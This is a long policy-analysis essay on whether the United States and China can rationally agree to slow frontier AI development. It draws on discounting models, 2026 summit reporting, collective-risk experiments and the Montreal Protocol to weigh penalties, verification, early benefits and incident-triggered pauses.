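The far-sighted leader would keep an agreement if the rival also kept it, but the short-sighted leader would break it. The far-sighted leader can predict this and races too, because holding back while the rival races is worse by 12. Both leaders would have preferred mutual restraint to both states racing.

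An agreement between these two needs to penalize only the short-sighted leader for breaking it. That leader must value avoiding the penalty at slightly more than 6.8, and the penalty must come while they are still in office. A trade sanction that takes effect within months could qualify, but a ten-year court case could not. Without penalties, the short-sighted leader would keep the agreement only if the catastrophe came within about four years of AGI, compared with about seventeen years for the far-sighted leader.

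### Which leader looks further ahead?

Trump's and Xi's ages make it doubtful that Trump is the short-sighted leader and Xi the far-sighted one. If AGI arrived in 2028 and a catastrophe followed in 2038, Trump would be 92 and long out of office, and Xi would be 85. A 35% chance of still being in power is probably generous for a ruler of that age. When a loss is that far away, both men resemble the short-sighted leader unless they care about what happens after they leave power.

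The number w measures how much a leader cares about the years after leaving office compared with years in office. A president who will certainly be gone when the catastrophe comes counts the catastrophe as w × 14.9, and would keep to mutual restraint only if w is above 0.81. A leader with a 10% chance of leaving each year would do so only if w is above 0.70. These thresholds are fairly close, and there is no estimate of w for either man.

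The American electoral calendar also has less effect if AGI comes after January 2029. Both the gain from AGI and the catastrophe would come after Trump left office, so a low w would reduce the weight he gives to each equally and would not favour racing for AGI. He would instead care mostly about what AI brings before he leaves, such as investment and sales. Patel forecasts that AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, which is close to the end of the term, so a delay of a few months could push that achievement past Trump's departure.

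Other evidence also suggests that the contrast between a short-sighted democracy and a far-sighted party state is too simple. China's official discount rate of 8% is higher than either American rate, although it dates from a period of very fast growth. The main targets in the "AI Plus" plan are one and four years away. The earlier evidence on autocrats suggested that a leader's security in office predicts a government's time horizon better than the type of regime does, but outsiders know little about how secure Xi feels.

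American voters might reward some restraint now. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. A president who showed restraint could win support from these people before the next election, even if any catastrophe it prevented would have come much later. But people can express concern in a poll without giving anything up, and the same people may vote on prices and jobs.

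American elections may matter more for how long promises last. Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in 2025, and a successor could abandon an agreement with China just as quickly. In the ten-year example at 3%, a state should hold back only if it is at least 81% confident that its rival will too. If the Chinese government saw a one-in-four chance that the next president would drop the deal, it could be at most 75% confident, even if it fully trusted the current president. Chinese promises may outlast an American presidency, but outsiders would find it harder to see whether China was keeping them.

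### Leader and follower

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that Washington fears slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears falling further behind. These similar-sounding fears affect the two states' choices differently.

Suppose that the leader has an 80% chance of building AGI first if both states race or both hold back. Racing alone would raise the leader's chance to 90%, or the follower's from 20% to 50%. If coming first is still worth 60 more than coming second, the temptation to race alone is 6 for the leader and 18 for the follower. A discounted loss of 14.9 exceeds only the leader's temptation, so the leader would keep an agreement and the follower would break it.

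Roussel and colleagues call this outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, "Subversion". But a leader that can tolerate a pause can't necessarily tolerate one while its rival races. In the example, a leader that holds back alone loses 18 in expected value from the race, and it gains no safety if one racer is enough to cause the danger.

How much time the leader can spare depends on whether one measures models or chips. The best Chinese open model trailed by about three months in early December. The United States' lead in chips may be longer. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China's own chips are probably many years behind. Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy at the time, so this is his claim rather than a measurement.

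The follower also cares whether restraint would make its position permanent. China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, according to *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026). This concern can matter more to China than the catastrophe. If China expected a mutual race to raise its chance of coming first from 20% to 40%, a deal that held it at 20% would reduce its stake in mutual restraint by 12. At a 3% discount rate, that stake would fall from 14.9 to 2.9. At 7%, it would fall to −1.8, and China would prefer the race.

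Salib wants the United States to threaten throttling to obtain a mutual deal. The threat could work because it would lower China's expected gain from racing and so raise its stake in an agreement. But it would have to be conditional. If China expects restrictions on its access to chips whether or not it cooperates, they give it no reason to hold back.

An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race for a powerful military technology is. It favours cooperation that brings transformative AI to both countries at about the same time, so that neither can dominate the other. A leader three months ahead gives up little by accepting this, but one several years ahead gives up a lot. The argument is therefore stronger for a state that expects its lead to stay short than for one that expects automated research to lengthen it.

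### From the September calls to the Shenzhen summit

The calls to slow AI development culminated on Saturday 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on the subject. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. The next day, Trump said that whoever wins AI wins.

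In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay a plan to contain China. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was milder, saying that all parties should "jointly promote the open and inclusive development of AI" (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*).

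Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, whom Castillo and Chan interviewed, asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power. To Beijing, a slowdown combined with chip limits looks much like a deal that keeps China in second place.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Trump wants to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi says the two countries have the ability and the duty to keep it "always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But Mills (*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as confirming "no specific new AI developments", and describes the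 result as a continuing dialogue, with talks on how the two countries would notify each other of incidents.

Five days later, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

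According to Reuters, Trump told reporters in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Three days later, Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

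BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish basic guardrails, but neither government has published a text. Bessent gave the only specific commitment, that humans should take part in all military decisions made with AI and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the commitment would work. The leaders' next meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

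### Cheap statements and costly acts

A government's statements are good evidence of its stake only if a government with less to lose would have said something else. Nearly all of the statements above fail this test. Xi might call for human control because China fears losing control of AI, wants to slow the country in the lead, or wants to look responsible to other countries. Trump might dismiss the danger because he doesn't believe in it, or because he thinks admitting it would weaken his position in the talks.

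Trump's changes of tone are therefore weak evidence that his view of the risk changed. From September to November, he kept much the same condition, that the United States must not lose its lead. Analysts using these statements should give that condition more weight than the words around it.

The military commitment is slightly better evidence, because it would rule out something specific. It covers more than the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But generals in both countries have their own reasons to keep control of major operations. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, which also means that the two states give up little of what they are competing for.

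Acts that involve a sacrifice are stronger evidence. The new chip limits cost American companies sales. China has ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence, which Bessent attributes to its effort to build its own. If he is right, China is accepting less computing power now in return for independence later. Both governments are giving up near-term gains for a better position later in the race, so neither looks simply impatient. That kind of patience can favour racing, as the example of lasting dominance showed.

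This record contains no case of either government giving up a comparable amount for safety. A worried government and an indifferent one would both refuse such a sacrifice if they expected their rival to race, so its absence does not show that either country's stake in mutual restraint is small. Steps that barely weaken a government's competitive position, such as admitting inspectors or funding safety research, are better evidence, since a worried government would take them and an indifferent one might not.

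In one such step, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, and OpenAI said it would follow, as Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution notes that this auditing remains voluntary and under the companies' control until the companies settle and publish the terms.

The United States may also have a selfish reason to show restraint in how it would use AI, since a frightened rival might strike first. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Saying so is unlikely to convince rivals, since a state planning such a threat would say the same thing.

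### Is mutual restraint rational for each state?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This is right for most of the examples here, as a claim about what both states should prefer. Both the leader who counts 14.9 and the one who counts 5.2 are better off if nobody races. The exceptions are a state that thinks restraint would leave it permanently in second place and one that expects racing to bring AI's benefits years sooner.

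But a state can choose only its own restraint and hope, or check, that the other does the same. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states that each side needs enough confidence that the other is constrained too. The leader who counts 14.9 needs to be 81% confident, while no level of confidence is enough for the leader who counts 5.2 unless there is a penalty.

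Babic and Wong (2026) think the US-China rivalry resembles a stag hunt, a coordination game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. The stag represents the benefits of cooperation, which in their view include preventing mistakes, such as overestimating the threat from the other side or using AI recklessly in a conflict. The comparison works well for preventing mistakes, because neither country gains much from the other's accidents, but less well for a freeze on frontier development, because a country that broke the freeze might gain far more than the small payoff the rabbit represents.

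*The Selfish Moratorium*, from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, makes the more careful claim that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under specific conditions, and treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question. The evidence from 2026 is not enough to settle that question, because it shows what the two governments said and what they did about chips, but not what probability either would assign to catastrophe.

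Many observers expect neither country to slow down. Niall Ferguson sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, limited only by money and physical resources. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) expresses similar doubt, though its full headline adds that readers shouldn't count the two leaders out either.

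These sceptics can be right about what governments will do, and Martin and Kelly can still be right about what would serve those governments. In a coordination game with too little trust, two rational states race even though each would rather not, and the summits of 2026 have given neither much reason to trust the other. Both states would also race in a prisoner's dilemma, so the outcome alone would not show which game they were in.

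The dispute therefore depends partly on verification. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If they are right and verification raises each side's confidence from, say, 60% to 85%, a leader who counts the catastrophe as 14.9 would switch from racing to holding back, even with the same stakes and discount rates. Verification would matter to a short-sighted leader only because it would make a penalty possible.

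### Could either country act alone?

The United States and China form what Olson called a privileged group if one of them is willing to pay for a safety measure alone, which depends on what the measure costs and how much it lowers the risk. The table shows the value of a 0.01 percentage point reduction in the probability of a catastrophe in ten years that would kill a tenth of the population. It excludes deaths abroad and holds the value of a life fixed.

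| Present value of a 0.01-point cut in risk | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | $24.6 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Highest official rate (7% for the United States, 8% for China) | $16.8 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 3%, for a leader with a 10% yearly chance of leaving who ignores later years | $8.6 billion | $5.8 billion |

AI safety and governance made up at most $10 billion of the package Shulman and Thornley costed. To justify spending that much, a programme would have to reduce risk by about 0.006 percentage points for the United States, at a 7% discount rate, and about 0.01 points for China, at 8%. Even for the short-sighted Chinese leader, 0.017 points would be enough. The expert panel's estimates imply that rapid AI progress adds 8 points of risk by 2100, so the programme would have to remove only a tiny part of that. If the total risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimate,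 it would have to remove up to a seventh of it, which is much harder to believe.

On most estimates, both countries have a large enough stake to pay for inexpensive safety measures even if the other does not, so discounting does not explain why either would neglect them. The same calculation cannot justify a pause by one country, because that country would mainly give up its position in the race, and its pause would lower the risk only if a second racer adds to the danger. Even then, a leader who counts the catastrophe as 5.2 would not pause alone.

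Amodei's essay ranked possible agreements with China from the most feasible to the least, which makes it a convenient list of measures to test.

| Measure | Would one country adopt it alone? |
|---|---|
| Banning narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Yes, because it gives up almost nothing in the race |
| Testing models before release for cyber and biological risks | Probably, if the tests are short |
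| A speed limit on AI that improves itself | Only a leader with time to spare |
| Pacing all AI development, or pausing it | No, unless a second racer adds much to the danger |

The first measure protects a country's own people from its own models, whatever the rival does. Testing models before release costs more. A month of tests would use up a third of a three-month lead in sales. The company could keep developing its next model during the tests, so it would lose revenue but little of its technical lead.

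Amodei argues that slowing self-improving AI from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. The argument depends on both sides accepting the limit. A leader acting alone could give up part of its lead for safety, but only until the follower had nearly caught up. The follower does not have this option because it has no lead to give up.

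The United States is closer than China to being able to provide safety alone, because it places a higher monetary value on the same reduction in risk and its rules would apply to the most advanced systems. China is better placed to deal with the danger from open-weight models, which criminals anywhere can use, because Chinese companies release many of the best ones. Bessent complained that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. Stricter testing of Chinese open-weight models before release would protect Chinese networks as well as American ones, though Chinese companies might lose some foreign users.

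Zhang and Du recommend that cooperation start with cyber incidents. They argue that an attack by an AI agent could spread to both countries through shared software and supply chains, so the United States can cooperate on containing such incidents without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together during the Cold War to prevent accidental nuclear detonations, while each kept its weapons.

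Each country gains by repairing its own software, so this part passes the test for acting alone. Reporting failures to the other country passes less easily because, as Zhang and Du point out, a disclosure makes everyone safer but burdens whoever makes it and may reveal a weakness to attackers. A government would want warnings in return before agreeing to give its own.

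## Bringing the rewards of cooperation forward

Warnings about cyberattacks could benefit both countries within months, whereas slowing AI development might not benefit either for decades. Negotiators can add earlier rewards or penalties to an agreement, or postpone the sacrifices it requires, even though they cannot choose when a catastrophe would come. These changes should help if groups cooperate less when the reward comes later. Several experiments have tested whether they do, mostly using games about climate change.

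### Delay in the collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the original game in 2008. Six players each received €40, and in each of ten rounds a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost it all with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) reports that most groups missed the target, and that only about half reached it even when the risk was 90%. At that risk, paying was clearly worthwhile, because each player would keep €20 for certain if everyone paid €20 but could expect only €4 if nobody paid.

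Players in that game collected their money immediately. *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) introduced a delay. Players always kept what was left of their €40, and each could also receive another €45. If a group reached €120, every member secured the €45; otherwise, there was a 90% chance that the group would lose it. The researchers varied when the €45 arrived, and in some groups they spent it on planting oak trees instead of paying it out. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) gives the results.

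| Reward for reaching the target | Groups that reached it | Average paid in by a group |
|---|---|---|
| €45 each, the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| €45 each, seven weeks later | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Oak trees, with benefits over decades | 0 of 11 | €57 |

Ordinary discounting cannot explain the drop from seven groups in ten to four. At 7% a year, a seven-week wait reduces the value of €45 by about 41 cents, but the €45 would have to lose half its value before paying stopped being worthwhile. The players may have been present-biased, or may have doubted that the money would come. The drop may also be due to luck, since with ten groups in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

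Chance probably doesn't explain why all eleven tree groups failed, but more than the delay had changed. The benefits also went to other people, many more of them, and in a form other than cash. A purely selfish player gains nothing from the trees however fast they grow, so the groups could have failed even if players didn't discount the future at all. By contrast, an AI catastrophe ten or twenty years away would mostly harm people who are alive now, including many of those deciding whether to race. The tree groups' results are therefore weak evidence of how delay alone would affect a government.

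In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues repeated the experiment with 180 people at the University of Western Australia. Nine of ten groups reached the target when the reward was money the next day, but only two of ten did when the reward was trees. Another ten groups played for trees but also read short messages about leaving a legacy, the helplessness of future generations and the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War, and seven of them reached the target.

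The messages increased the weight players gave to what happens after their own time (w in the earlier formula for leaders), without bringing any reward forward. So w looks easier to change than the date of a catastrophe, at least for a few minutes. But the messages openly argued for climate action, and players read them just before paying, so some may simply have done what the researchers seemed to want.

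A more recent experiment suggests that a lack of concern for the future is often not the main obstacle to cooperation. In *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) let players take from a stock of 60 units, which was renewed for the next "generation" of players only if the current one took 30 or fewer. When one person decided for the first generation, 97.8% left enough. When three people decided at once without talking, 69.9% of players kept to their share of the 30 units. If such choices are independent, all three players keep to their share only about a third of the time, although some took little enough to make up for others. Most players were willing to give something up for their successors but could not count on their contemporaries to do the same. An earlier reward may therefore do little to help two states cooperate if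 they don't trust each other, unless it also gives each a reason to expect the other's restraint.

### A race with immediate gains

Unlike in those games, a player in Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race could win by getting ahead. Players, recruited online, earned 2.4 units in a round by choosing Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, and 1 unit each if both chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The winner received 100 units but could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

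After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after seeing the first results.

The rival's last move mattered more. Players who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead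 were no more careful than those behind.

The payoffs help explain why the size of the risk made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step and has only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99. Choosing Safe every round brings a tie and a payoff of 59. Taking away the extra income from the one Unsafe round would lower the expected payoff only to about 98, so an early penalty in such a race has to be large compared with the final prize to deter a risky step.

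The experiment shows how people treat a danger that builds up, but it shows little about their patience because the session took only about twenty minutes. It also did not test any measures to change their behaviour. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours* describes plans for experiments on penalties, rewards and safety agreements in AI races, and their results would be more useful to a negotiator.

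### From volunteers to governments

An experiment can change one thing, such as the date of a payment, while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible with historical cases. It can therefore show that timing or a rival's behaviour affects some people's choices, but not how much either would affect a government, which has expert advisers, can make treaties and can punish cheating. The prize in the AI race experiment was worth only £2. Jacquet writes in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* that one of the tree groups reached €116, and that groups might have cooperated more if players had been able to build reputations or to reward and punish each other.

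Results also vary greatly with who plays. When Vicens and colleagues ran the original game at the 90% risk with visitors to a fair in Barcelona, every group reached the target. Success rose from half of the groups to all of them with a different crowd and setting, so seven in ten is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a treaty with quick rewards would hold. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided players into six "countries" of three people each. This is a little closer to diplomacy, but these groups lacked the armies, voters and secret laboratories that real countries can have.

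### Early costs and late benefits in the Montreal Protocol

Governments have sometimes accepted early costs for distant benefits. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze the use of CFCs from 1989 and cut it by 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Industry would begin paying almost immediately, while most of the cancers the treaty prevented would have occurred decades later.

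The American government had worked out what it stood to gain. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, Moore (1987) estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive then or born by 2075. Moore valued those lives at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Five days later, the Domestic Policy Council's cabinet briefing, *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), called the costs of doing nothing "potentially enormous". The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) put the benefits from avoided cancers at $1.4 trillion to $3.5 trillion, depending on the policy, and the costs at $7 billion to $65 billion, so even the lowest benefit was more than twenty times the highest cost.

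These are present values, so they depend on the discount rate. Moore gives no rate and mentions only "standard assumptions". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), describes the government's rate as relatively low and thinks it may reflect some altruism towards future Americans. A higher rate would not necessarily have reversed the result. Adding five percentage points would divide the present value of a benefit fifty years away by about eleven, so Moore's ratio would still be about 9 to 1. If the average benefit came after 75 years, the ratio would be between 2 and 3 to 1, and if it came after a hundred years, the costs would exceed the benefits.

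Sunstein's comparison of the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change supports the view that the size of the benefits mattered more than their timing. Both treaties required sacrifices whose benefits would mostly come generations later. The Senate approved Montreal unanimously, but the United States rejected Kyoto. Prominent analyses at the time found that Montreal's benefits to the United States far exceeded its costs, while Kyoto's costs far exceeded its benefits. According to Sunstein, the United States would have gained from meeting its Montreal commitments even if no other country had met theirs. In Olson's terms, it was a privileged group of one, and it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

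Other participants did need earlier rewards. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had dismissed the danger as speculative in the 1970s, but it backed international limits in 1986, when it was making progress on safe substitutes. Sunstein thinks American producers probably saw a commercial opportunity, since limits would create a market where they expected to beat foreign companies. A firm could profit from that market within a few years. European governments, especially the British, resisted limits for longer, partly to protect companies that exported CFCs.

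DuPont also warned that production might move to countries outside the treaty. The protocol therefore required its members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year after it took effect. A country that stayed out would lose customers long before anyone could measure the treaty's effect on cancer rates. The treaty took effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country was bound while most of its competitors were still outside.

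The danger also became visible early. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, and the hole grew to the size of the United States. The hole caused few cancers, but it drew wide public attention and transformed the negotiations.

The comparison with AI fails mainly because giving up CFCs did not threaten any country's security. A country that cheated could gain a share of the market for coolants and propellants, which substitutes were about to take over. Nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that would bring the same military and commercial advantages without the danger. The import ban would also be hard to copy. It worked because countries had something to lose by staying out of the treaty. The United States already limits China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to do so would have little force unless it also offered to lift the limits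 in return for restraint. The American government could also base its estimates on medical evidence about ultraviolet light, whereas informed people's estimates of the risk from AI differ by more than a factor of a hundred.

### Four measures and the terms they change

The ten-year example at a 7% discount rate is a convenient way to test measures that could change the timing. In that example, a state that races alone comes out 1.8 ahead, and a measure has to remove that advantage before an agreement can hold.

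| Measure | Term it changes |
|---|---|
| Early shared benefits | Reduce the gains given up under restraint |
| Early penalties for racing | Reduce the temptation to race |
| Signing now, with limits that bind later | Postpones the gains given up, so discounting shrinks them |
| Faster detection | Reduces the temptation, because cheating pays for less time |

Early benefits and postponed limits can increase the effective stake, so they may help even if the two states see no shared interest in restraint. Penalties and detection don't change the stake because they add no benefit when both states comply, so they can make an agreement hold only if both states already want one.

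### Early benefits and early penalties

Burning less coal gives people cleaner air long before it affects the climate, as Time's *Why We Don't Care About Saving Our Grandchildren From Climate Change* points out. AI safety could bring similar early benefits, such as fewer cyberattacks and models that companies can trust with valuable work. States could add other early benefits to an agreement, including access to each other's chips, markets or medical research.

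In the example, benefits worth 0.45 a year for five years would make up for the 1.8, while a single benefit in year ten would have to be worth 3.6. But the benefits must stop if a state races. If the rival needs two years to notice, a state that races still gets the first two years' benefits, so only the prospect of losing the last three deters it. The yearly benefit then has to be 0.80.

The easiest benefits to share, such as safety research and repairs to common software, are hard to take back, so they give a state little reason to keep an agreement. Access to chips and the best models is easy to withdraw, but while it lasts it helps a rival that secretly plans to race. Shared safety research may still be worth having because it lowers the risk directly, but negotiators should not count it as an incentive to comply.

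Early penalties matter most when a leader cares little about the years after leaving office. The short-sighted leader in the comparison of the United States and China would gain 6.8 by racing alone. To deter this leader, a penalty has to be about 7.8 if it arrives after one year and about 13.4 if it arrives after five.

Penalties usually hurt the state that imposes them. American companies lose money under a ban on chip sales, as Chinese companies do under a ban on mineral exports. A government that discovers its rival is racing may also put its effort into catching up rather than imposing a penalty. States could make the penalty more certain if each left a large deposit with a third country, which would keep it if that state broke the agreement. But both states would need to trust whoever judged violations, and a great power would probably not agree to a deposit as large as the value it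 places on AI dominance. A harsh enough penalty could also look like an attempt to cripple the rival, and so cause the war that the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Signing now and slowing later

A government may agree to limits that start later even if it would refuse to start them today. In 1987, the signatories in Montreal agreed to a 50% cut that began eleven years later. In the invented example of two rivals, each gives up 40 in year five, and the effective stake at a 7% discount rate is −2. If the limits begin only when AI reaches a dangerous level of capability, and this delays the loss of 40 until year eight, the stake rises to +3.

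That improvement assumes that racing is safe until the threshold. If more than about a ninth of the added danger came from racing before the threshold, the stake would still be negative even if the limits were postponed.

A binding agreement can also overcome present bias. If a government that keeps postponing restraint commits today to start next year, it avoids restraint for now but can't postpone it again. But an agreement binds a great power only as far as someone can enforce it, and whoever leads when the threshold arrives will have the most to gain by withdrawing. If the agreement then freezes the two states' positions, each also has a reason to race harder beforehand to be ahead when the freeze begins.

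Another difficulty is that nobody knows exactly which capability is dangerous. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which players faced a disaster if they crossed a threshold. Players who knew where the threshold was were in a coordination game and almost always avoided the disaster, even if they were unsure how bad it would be. Uncertainty about the threshold's location turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed.

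A treaty could still set a precise trigger, such as a score on an agreed test, and inspectors could tell whether a model had exceeded it. But each player in the experiment knew that one more step would bring disaster, so restraint was in their own interest. A state whose model exceeded the agreed score would know only that it had broken a rule, and might well believe that the next step was safe. The trigger would make violations easier to see, but without the fear that made cooperation work in the laboratory, the treaty would also need penalties.

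### Detecting a race sooner

Fudenberg and Koh found that slow detection can make pacing fail. The same effect appears in the ten-year example if AGI is five years away and the advantage from racing alone grows steadily until the rival notices and starts racing too. A state that cheats undetected for all five years gains 12, while one whose rival notices after a year gains 2.4. At a 7% discount rate, cheating isn't worthwhile if the rival would notice within about four years and three months. For the short-sighted leader, who counts the catastrophe as only 5.2, the limit is about two years and two months.

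Of the four measures, detection depends least on anyone's patience. Both limits give inspectors a realistic chance of detecting large data centres, but probably not a new algorithm that a small team keeps secret. A two-year limit is also far too long if self-improving AI can produce a decisive lead in a few months.

Seeing that a rival is racing does not by itself stop the race. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment saw each other's choices after every round and still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Many responded to an unsafe move with one of their own. Fast detection can therefore spread a race quickly if the only available response is to join in, and false alarms make this worse. An inspection system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each month has a 45% chance of at least one in five years. An agreement that collapsed at the first alarm would therefore have an almost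 even chance of failing within five years, even if both sides complied. Allowing time to check alarms reduces this danger but gives a real cheat a longer head start.

Inspectors may also learn how a model works or what an attacker should target. A leading state has more to lose from this than a follower, and a state that fears a preventive strike may refuse to open its data centres to inspectors, whatever it is offered in return.

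### Incidents as early costs

An AI incident could make states give more weight now to a later danger, as the ozone hole did. Some AI harms were already a diplomatic issue in 2026, as Bessent's complaint about cyberattacks showed.

Incidents are losses in their own right, and discounting barely reduces them because they come early. In the ten-year example at 7%, racing alone stops being worthwhile if it also brings the state incident losses of 0.26 a year for ten years. That figure counts only incidents that pacing would have prevented. If the catastrophe's loss of 1,000 stands for the deaths of a tenth of Americans, at $10 million a life, 0.26 is about $86 billion a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was far from sure of even one event on that scale by 2050, so losses near that level every year are well beyond what most experts expect soon.

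Incidents are also evidence about the later danger, and even a slight change in a government's estimate can matter. If a government concludes from an incident that racing adds 2.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe instead of 2, racing alone is no longer worthwhile. Incidents matter mainly because of what governments learn from them, so an alarming failure that does little damage may encourage more restraint than a very damaging one that everybody already understands.

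If engineers fix the fault in a few days, governments may instead conclude that engineers will always be able to fix such faults. The ozone hole came back every year, and scientists could trace it to the same chemicals that would cause the later cancers. But AI incidents have many causes, and a company can repair each one separately and call the problem solved.

Alarm also fades. If alarm about an incident in December 2026 faded as fast as German voters' gratitude after the Elbe flood, a little over a third of it would remain when the next American president took office in January 2029. Fear may last longer than gratitude, especially if incidents keep happening, so this is only a rough estimate.

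The talks on incident notification and the plans for outside audits suggest that governments have become more willing to gather information about AI's dangers, but neither country has accepted a limit on its own development. It is unclear how much incidents contributed to these talks and plans, since the companies themselves were calling for a slower pace at the same time. A few months is too short a time to tell whether the concern will fade or lead to stricter rules.

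Governments could make the effect of an incident last longer by agreeing on the response beforehand. For example, any loss of control above a certain size could automatically start a three-month pause in both countries. They would choose the rule before either knew whose system would fail, and officials would not have to win support for a pause after each incident. But the pause would also give a country a strong reason to hide its failures, so its rival might learn less about them than under a simple promise to exchange warnings.
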